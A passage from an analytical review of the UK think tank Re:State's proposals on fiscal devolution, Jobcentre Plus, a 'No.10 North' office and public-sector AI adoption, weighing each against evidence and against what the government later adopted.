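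Walker and colleagues say international evidence suggests that fiscal decentralisation can raise productivity and growth. But in *What People get Wrong about Fiscal Devolution*, Sandford finds that experience abroad does not clearly support claims that fiscal devolution guarantees councils more money, better decisions or faster growth. He thinks financial stability is a stronger argument for it. Riley (2026) reviews the evidence in *Fiscal devolution and place investment* and concludes that devolution works when it builds local capability and fails when it only passes risk down from the centre.

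The obvious worry about decentralisation is that it could widen regional inequality. In the Academy of Social Sciences' *The Missing Piece*, Walker acknowledges that wealthier regions might gain most, but says the evidence indicates that decentralisation may narrow the gaps by letting poorer regions fit policies to local needs, though this depends partly on what central government does. This cautious claim is easier to defend than the league table, but it gives less support to any particular plan.

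Researchers could learn more by following regions of one country before and after a change. In England, the government has decided to give every mayor a share of income tax from the same date, so the only areas left for comparison are those without mayors, which will differ in other ways too. England might have provided a good test if a few established authorities had gone first, as Sandford had expected.

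### Jobcentres and the case for central control

*No job for the centre* (2026), another Re:State paper, applies the argument for devolution to a national service. Jobcentre Plus, part of the Department for Work and Pensions, helps people find work and checks that benefit claimants are looking for it. Re:State would abolish Jobcentre Plus and devolve employment support, on the grounds that local job markets differ and a mayor is better placed than a national department to connect job advice with nearby colleges, health services and employers.

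Others would stop short of abolition. Paxton and Ford, in *Andy Burnham is right to devolve employment support*, back the prime minister's plan to devolve more of the help for people who are long-term unemployed or out of work through ill health. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants Jobcentre Plus to answer to the areas it serves as well as to the department.

One argument for keeping control at the centre is equal standards. Benefits are national, and claimants may reasonably expect the same conditions and quality of help wherever they live. Another is redistribution. Areas with high unemployment tend to have weak tax bases, and in a recession income tax receipts fall just as more people need help. The Treasury can borrow to cover the difference much more easily than a mayor can.

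Some local authorities may not be able to do the work. The Local Government Association welcomed the government's devolution plans but warned of pressure on capacity, according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA welcomes “positive step” towards wider devolution in ‘Rewiring the State’ paper* (2026). The Treasury evidently shares this concern, since it is giving strategic authorities £150 million in 2027–28 to prepare.

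Councils' weak capacity is a better reason to devolve slowly than to avoid devolving at all, because councils will not build up skills for work that Whitehall does. A national grant could deal with much of the redistribution problem. Equal standards are harder to reconcile with devolution, because some areas will make bad choices. Supporters of abolishing Jobcentre Plus need to say how much variation between areas they would accept, and what would happen to a jobseeker in an area that ran the service poorly.

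### The plan for No.10 North

Andy Burnham announced on 29 June 2026 that he would create a "No.10 North" in Manchester to drive regeneration and move power to the regions. According to Prospect, it was ready for him to open on 23 July, three days after he became prime minister. Re:State published its proposals for running it between those dates.

In Re:State's *Building No 10 North*, the think tank warns that the new office could become "a slice of Whitehall with a Manchester postcode". It proposes four permanent units:

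- **Devolution.** Every department would publish a yearly assessment of which functions it could hand over, with evidence for keeping the rest. The unit would also pursue the 2.5p income tax plan.
- **Subnational investment and growth.** Officials would keep a single national list of important regional projects, and bring together the departments and investors needed to get them built.
- **System democratisation.** This unit would look for public bodies' functions to devolve, starting with the housing agency Homes England. Strategic authorities would take over its affordable-housing funding and about 9,000 hectares of land.
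- **Local public services innovation.** Mixed teams of local and central staff would test new ways of running services, and identify which national rules stood in the way.

A Transformation Directorate, with its own strategy, policy and delivery teams, would support all four. A Cabinet-level minister would lead No.10 North, which would have about 300 staff within 12 to 18 months, including 100 to 120 from the housing and local government ministry. The Prime Minister would work there at least one day in an ordinary week.

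Re:State relies on the Treasury's campus in Darlington as a precedent. Treasury insiders regard the campus as a success, and more than 80 per cent of its civil servants are local recruits. That figure, like Sweetland's figure for newcomers there, covers who works at the campus and doesn't measure how they make decisions.

Re:State says that No.10 North should not directly replicate any London team, apart from some private office functions, yet it proposes "north wings" of a strategy unit, a policy unit and a delivery unit. London already has a No.10 Delivery Unit. Re:State's safeguard is an "anti-duplication plan", published within six weeks, that would name the Whitehall teams due to move or shrink, so outsiders could at least check whether they did.

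Flinders and other academic critics of a stronger centre object that it repeats past failures. Flinders was writing in 2024 about the Institute for Government's plan for the centre, not No.10 North, but the objection applies here too. Re:State answers that No.10 North would exist to give power away, and that most of its functions should eventually become unnecessary. There is some logic to this, because if departments are holding on to power, as officials told Reform, somebody above them may have to make them give it up. But the plan sets no date for winding No.10 North down, and its staff would have an incentive to find more to do.

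### What ministers agreed with, and who influenced whom

Darren Jones gave his speech *Remaking the state* to Re:State's conference when he expected to lose his job within weeks, and the government published it on 1 July 2026. He said there was "a lot we agree" on and, like Re:State, complained of too many layers of approval and of the assumption that Whitehall is best placed to solve problems. He had been surprised to learn that combined authorities could not have an official who reported directly to the Treasury, and that Whitehall departments had to speak for them. London headcount had risen as powers moved out, so he warned Whitehall that "devolution must mean devolution, not duplication".

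The main disagreement was over Jones's plan for a delivery unit in every department, with a project manager or delivery expert in each minister's office. Departments would pay for the units from existing budgets. Critics had asked whether departments weren't already delivery units. Jones replied that some had no team tracking progress on their main objectives, and that a minister can chase only so many issues in weekly meetings. He said the education and health departments, which had such teams, did better against their objectives and moved faster.

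Jones makes a good practical point, but there is little evidence for it. He gave no figures, and progress may be easier to track in education and health because they can count pupils and patients. Re:State accepts much of his reasoning in its plan for a Delivery Unit North, but would apply it at the centre rather than in each department.

Jones also supported a proper department for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the Future Governance Forum's *A man in a hurry*, Burnham has moved in that direction by placing No.10 North in a new Office of the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called No.10 North a "gimmick" (House of Lords Library, 2026).

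Burnham's cabinet then published the Cabinet Office's *Rewiring the State* (2026) on 31 July. Dunton (2026), in *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*, described it as a seven-page policy statement. Ministers promised to shrink the centre, to cover all of England with strategic authorities by the end of 2028, and not to duplicate functions they transfer. HM Treasury's *The Fiscal Devolution Roadmap* (2026) gave more detail on tax in October.

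| Re:State's proposal | The government's plan |
|---|---|
| 2.5p of income tax for established mayoral authorities | A share of income tax for every mayoral authority from April 2028, with details due in the 2027 Spending Review |
| Mayoral authorities keep all growth in business rates | Mayors get 20 per cent of growth from 2027; local government as a whole is to keep all business rates by the end of the decade |
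| Devolution by default, with yearly assessments by departments | Devolution by default, with secretaries of state having to justify keeping a service at the centre |
| Review public bodies and devolve suitable functions, starting with Homes England | Examine whether to move public bodies' functions to local leaders or departments |

The similarities are striking, but they do not prove that Re:State caused any of this. On income tax, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked officials for a roadmap in March 2026, before Re:State's *Design principles for the fiscal devolution roadmap* (2026) and *Taxing for take-off* came out in June. The idea was also much older. An article in The MJ mentions a 2019 report on local income tax whose co-author, Neil Amin-Smith, later advised Reeves. Re:State may have affected the details, but it did not put income tax on the agenda. The Treasury credits "evidence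 and challenge" from think tanks in general.

The timing is more suggestive for public bodies. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a crackdown on them in March 2025, within weeks of *Quangocracy*. LabourList (2025) described this as "a rapid about-turn" and used the same 60 per cent figure. But ministers may well have been working on the change already, since a government is unlikely to plan one of that size in a few weeks.

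"Devolve by default" is the best candidate for a policy that Re:State directly influenced. Re:State had published a paper with that title and cited it in its No.10 North plan ten days before the cabinet adopted the principle. But others could easily have arrived at the phrase independently. Burnham was a mayor who wanted more powers long before he wrote for Re:State's 2025 collection, and he may have influenced the think tank as much as it influenced him. A minister's or official's account of where the policy came from would be much better evidence, as would the adoption of an unusual detail such as the 2.5p share.

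The Treasury's roadmap leaves income tax rates and thresholds the same across England. Phillips (2026), in *A sensible start to fiscal devolution*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies comment, approves of the direction but thinks some details need rethinking. Ali, Riachi and Lucas (2026), in *Completing the (road)map*, expect the mayors' share to be at least equal to their integrated settlements, and point out that mayors could borrow against it. Walker (2026), in *Fiscal devolution*, calls the roadmap a good start but wants local leaders to have more freedom over tax rates and keep more of the revenue growth. Only the changes Walker wants would make much difference to the share of tax that local governments control.

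## Studies of government technology, and the proposals on AI

Re:State wants Whitehall to give away power over taxes and Jobcentres, but on technology it mostly wants the centre to do more. In four papers between September 2024 and October 2026, its researchers asked central government to fund AI projects, make AI easier to buy and push departments to replace old computer systems. These positions can be consistent, because departments that share software benefit when the centre sets the standards. But the technology papers qualify the programme's general complaint that the centre hoards power.

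### The four papers and their sponsors

*Getting the machine learning* (Hill and Eke, 2024) used interviews and case studies to explain why so little AI had reached public services. Hill and Eke blamed weak central leadership, gaps in funding, excessive caution and "pilotitis", meaning small trials that never grow. They advised government to start with tools that already worked, such as software for automating routine processes, instead of waiting for better ones. Their findings about government have aged better than this advice, which concerned the AI of 2024 and not today's.

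*AI and the productivity revolution in government* (Eke and Hill, 2025) drew on four roundtables with senior people leading AI adoption in government. UKAuthority quotes its conclusion that "the problem is mainly cultural". Eke and Hill did not think money was holding departments back, because language models were cheap and guidance was plentiful. Five months earlier, they had asked for £1 billion. Both positions can be right, because rebuilding a service around a language model is expensive even when the licence is cheap.

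The eight proposals on AI would have departments report their adoption plans, evaluate every pilot in a standard way and compete to find the best new ideas. Government would pay to expand successful pilots, simplify procurement, raise specialists' pay and train officials in Grades 6 and 7. It would also repair old systems and data gradually while expanding AI in frontline services. Most of these proposals change budgets, rules or equipment. If they work, officials' attitudes were probably a response to their incentives, and it is reasonable to suspect the same of the "bias" towards process that the programme describes.

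*From legacy to leadership* (Ganesharatnam and Hill, 2026) treats legacy IT (old systems that are costly to maintain or hard to change) as the main obstacle. Much of its data comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, so that data doesn't depend on whom Ganesharatnam and Hill interviewed. According to City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*, the government had put nearly a quarter of the 319 central systems it assessed in its highest risk category. Of the high-risk systems, 28 per cent had no money for repairs. About 15 per cent of public bodies could not say accurately what old technology they had.

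The latest paper, Re:State's *The Scaling State*, contains 20 ideas for changing how government funds, buys and tests AI. It proposes an annual Technology Statement from ministers and an independent Office for Technology Assessment, arguing that government publishes digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggles to turn them into results.

Newton, a consultancy, sponsored the 2025 paper. Ark Data Centres supported the legacy paper, and Accenture, which sells technology services to governments, supported *The Scaling State*. Smart Thinking names no sponsor in its summary of the 2024 paper.

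Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Re:State calls for taskforce to modernise government IT* that Ark runs a joint venture with the Cabinet Office and that its chief executive called the legacy paper "timely and constructive". As a data centre company, Ark may well gain when departments abandon old machines. That is a reason to look harder at the paper's remedies, but not to doubt the figures that came from government. However, Hill criticises procurement rules built for "five-year outsourcing deals for managed services companies", which does little to promote large contractors.

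The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem than the sponsors. People who lead AI projects know where the projects get stuck, but like the reformers Reform interviewed in 2023, they have a motive to blame resistance, even when a pilot ended because it wasn't much good. To find out how often that happens, Re:State would need a list of pilots chosen regardless of how they turned out, with the cost and results of each. No such list seems to exist. Say reports in *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services* that the institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, found that nobody has a comprehensive view of where public services use AI.

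### One AI project, from pilot to wider use

The DVLA, which issues driving licences, processes 45,000 letters a day, according to the ministerial statement *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (UK Parliament, 2025). If an AI tool that sorted these letters and drafted replies saved one minute per letter, it would free 750 hours a day, the work of about 100 full-time staff.

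*Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, cites a survey from around March 2024 in which 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting or planning AI tools. The MPs found little evidence of successful use at scale and no systematic way of sharing lessons from pilots. The DVLA's team might therefore repeat an experiment that another agency had already finished. An interviewee in Eke's *AI could transform Whitehall* (2024) thought that officials ran pilots to look cool, "not because it'll do anything". Reform's standard evaluation is meant to deal with this. King goes further in *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI*, arguing that new spending should depend on departments publishing evaluations of their existing pilots.

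A team whose pilot works needs money to expand it, and Reform's interviewees said projects most often fail at this stage. One told Eke that officials thank the supplier, promise to get in touch at the next call for bids and never do. In 2024 Reform proposed a £1 billion fund over three years for six proven kinds of use, with most of the money going to expansion. A pilot that met its success criteria would get funding automatically, without another round of bidding.

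This would be quicker, but the results of trials can be hard to interpret. Hill describes three government trials of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the largest, 20,000 officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence of higher productivity. If the threshold for automatic funding had been 20 minutes, only the largest trial would have passed, and the Department for Work and Pensions would have missed it by a minute.

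Hill infers from these trials that how departments introduce a tool "really matters". That is plausible, but the departments also do different work, and the 26-minute figure is the officials' own estimate. An automatic rule needs a measure that is harder to inflate, such as the number of letters answered correctly per day.

Next, the DVLA has to buy the software. Hill reports that government signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these don't make it easier for departments to buy the companies' products. None of the three appears on the main frameworks, the lists of approved suppliers through which government buys almost all its technology. Developers can reach the models through existing cloud contracts, but commercial teams are often unsure whether this counts as a new purchase. Officials also don't want to be responsible for tying a department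 to the wrong supplier.

Re:State wants a new route for buying the most advanced AI, and points to the United States, where federal agencies got ChatGPT and Claude for $1 a year each and Gemini for 47 cents. These prices are probably introductory offers, and they increase the risk of lock-in. The Public Accounts Committee had also heard concerns about lock-in and about a few large companies dominating the market. A good route would therefore have to make it easy to leave a supplier as well as to join one.

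The project also needs people who can build and check it. The Public Accounts Committee reports that about half of the civil service's advertised digital and data roles went unfilled in 2024. Reform emphasises pay, but Laura Gilbert, who set up the government's Incubator for AI, recruited engineers without matching industry salaries. She told MPs, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025), that she used a four-hour coding test and offered recruits the chance to improve people's lives. She thought the usual civil service interviews, which ask about past behaviour, were "really hit and miss" for technical jobs. Changing the test would be much cheaper than a pay rise, though Gilbert also said that the gap in pay can't be too large.

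Somebody has to decide whether the tool is safe before it goes live, because a reply that wrongly tells a driver with epilepsy to keep driving could kill someone. Eke complains that government's AI guidance runs to hundreds of pages and still lacks specifics, and wants a simple set of principles. The 2024 paper also proposed a central team to vouch for common products, Dunton (2024) reported in *Think tank calls for creation of 'Government Data and AI Service'*. That would save departments from repeating basic security checks, but the DVLA would still need to test products on its own post, because one that summarises meetings well may be bad at medical letters.

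Finally, the tool has to work with the agency's records. If these sit in an old system it can't read, staff will have to copy information across by hand and will lose much of the minute saved. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) had already identified legacy systems and access to data as barriers to AI. Ganesharatnam and Hill propose a Digital Modernisation Taskforce inside the Government Digital Service to take on the riskiest systems across departments. They would also require a Technology Impact Assessment for major policies that depend on technology, and yearly reports on legacy risks from accounting officers, the senior officials who answer to Parliament for spending.

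Ganesharatnam and Hill also want government to start "funding services, not projects", as Government Transformation's *Government must act on “ticking time bomb” of outdated software* puts it, so that maintenance money doesn't stop when a project ends. The centre would match what departments spend on repairs. This helps agencies that can find half the money, but the systems with no repair funding may belong to agencies that can't. If a replacement cost £10 million, such an agency would still have to find £5 million.

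Their hospital example shows the harm that delay can do. Two data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS trust in London, failed during the heatwave of July 2022. The incident lasted for weeks, partly because the trust had 371 legacy systems that few people understood in detail. City AM puts the unplanned technology spending at £1.4 million, while HEFMA's *The true cost of legacy tech* gives £1.4 billion, surely a misprint. The smaller figure wouldn't justify replacing hundreds of systems, so the case for replacing them rests on the disruption to patients.

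Even a working tool may not save the DVLA money. Hill warns that if people get AI but staffing and processes stay the same, they may just work a little less hard. He therefore wants "middle-out" teams of technical staff who work inside departments, choose where AI would help most and receive central funding as they show results. This is a considerable retreat from the 2024 plan, in which the centre would have picked the priority uses.

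A survey from outside the programme suggests he is right about where the gap lies. Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA union for *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a Fabian Society report. About 27 per cent had tried to use AI to improve how their team worked, and 18 per cent said colleagues had adopted the result, so about two in three attempts spread at least a little. Ideas spread within a team fairly often, but seem not to reach the rest of the department.

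### Does government worry too much about AI?

Hill and Eke argue that officials compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the services people get now. In principle they are right. Suppose DVLA staff get 2 per cent of replies wrong, or 900 a day, and the tool gets 1 per cent wrong, or 450. If officials rejected the tool because it makes mistakes, people would get 450 more wrong replies a day than they would with it.

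But the average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may notice them, whereas software can repeat the same mistake for years for everyone in the same situation. If most of the 450 errors fell on drivers with one medical condition, the tool could do more harm than the clerks did.

Eke's supporting example is a case of this. "There were plenty of humans in the loop", one of his interviewees said of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. "It still failed terribly." Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. It wrongly reported that money was missing from branches, and more than 700 Post Office workers faced prosecution. Adding a person to a process clearly doesn't make it safe, but the humans here failed because they believed the computer. Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal*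 points out that the Post Office treated Horizon as infallible even though investigators accepted that it had flaws, which makes the case a strange reason to be more relaxed about software.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a better lesson in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article. They want policymakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, starting with what the person is there to do. At the DVLA, that would probably mean giving clerks the original letter and enough time to read it, counting how often they overrule the tool and making it easy for drivers to challenge a decision.

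Ministers do consider the cost of going without AI. Their January 2025 statement put the cost of failing to adopt new technology at £45 billion a year. Such estimates are very rough, and those Eke cites for AI's potential savings range from £4.8 billion to £40 billion. The complaint that officials ignore this cost is more convincing about the official who signs off a single project, because people will blame that official if the tool fails but will blame the DVLA if the backlog of letters grows.

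There is also evidence of too little caution. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records on the government website where they explain how they use algorithms in decisions. The Public Accounts Committee called for proof that checks on high-risk AI were robust, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found too little evidence that AI in public services works. Officials' use of AI has grown quickly, and they often use tools their employer did not provide. Hill reports that the first chief AI officer at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, couldn't track what the department was using.

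Government therefore seems slow to approve projects and lax about unapproved use. The two are probably connected, since officials who can't get an approved tool will use whatever is on their phones. This is a stronger argument for quicker approval than Horizon is, and it doesn't require relaxing standards.

Otto and Donaghy's respondents described red tape and aversion to risk, which supports part of Reform's complaint. But they were divided on how fast to move, as 41 per cent wanted their department to adopt AI faster and 34 per cent did not. Only 29 per cent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and 66 per cent wanted more say. These findings should be treated with some caution, because the FDA, a union, supported the research and unions favour consultation. Still, the staff who handle the letters know which ones are difficult, whereas Re:State held its roundtables with senior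 figures.

### The merger of January 2025

Hill and Eke's main structural proposal in 2024 was a Government Data and AI Service, with specialists assigned to each department. Four months later, the government created a new digital centre inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| | Reform's proposal, September 2024 | The government's plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
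| Structure | A separate AI service alongside the Government Digital Service | One merged Government Digital Service, including the Central Digital and Data Office |
| Incubator for AI | Joins the AI service | Joins the merged service |
| Leadership | A government chief AI officer, with directors for priority uses | A digital leader on every executive team and board by 2026 |
| Adoption of AI | The new service drives it across the public sector | An "AI adoption unit" builds and deploys AI |
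| Money | A £1 billion fund over three years | A promise to reform how government funds technology |

Ministers had announced the move to DSIT in July 2024, so Reform's paper can't have caused it. Hill and Eke praised the decision and asked the government to go further. They wanted two services, but the government chose one. The AI adoption unit is closer to their idea, though any government that wanted more AI might have set one up.

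It is unclear whether the merged service can make departments do anything. Gilbert told MPs that with the right backing, "it does not matter where it sits". Richard Pope, who helped build GOV.UK, asked whether ministers would support the service when it wanted to back a project that was good for the country but whose business case looked weak. The Public Accounts Committee was "seriously concerned" that DSIT lacked the leverage to drive change. Sedwill and other senior officials had told Reform much the same about the Cabinet Office, and moving the digital teams to another department doesn't obviously solve the problem.

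In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that government spends £26 billion a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan. The Institute for Government thought the government's later digital roadmap was ambitious but lacked an adequate path to delivery.

Re:State's Technology Statement would respond to this problem by requiring ministers to say each year what they planned, what they had achieved and what remained to be done. Hill compares this with the Budget, where the independent Office for Budget Responsibility judges the government against its own objectives. The comparison is fair only if the Statement contains numbers that outsiders can check, because otherwise it will be another digital strategy. A count of the pilots that departments started, expanded and stopped, with reasons, would be a good start, and would also show whether pilotitis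 is as common as Reform's interviewees believed.
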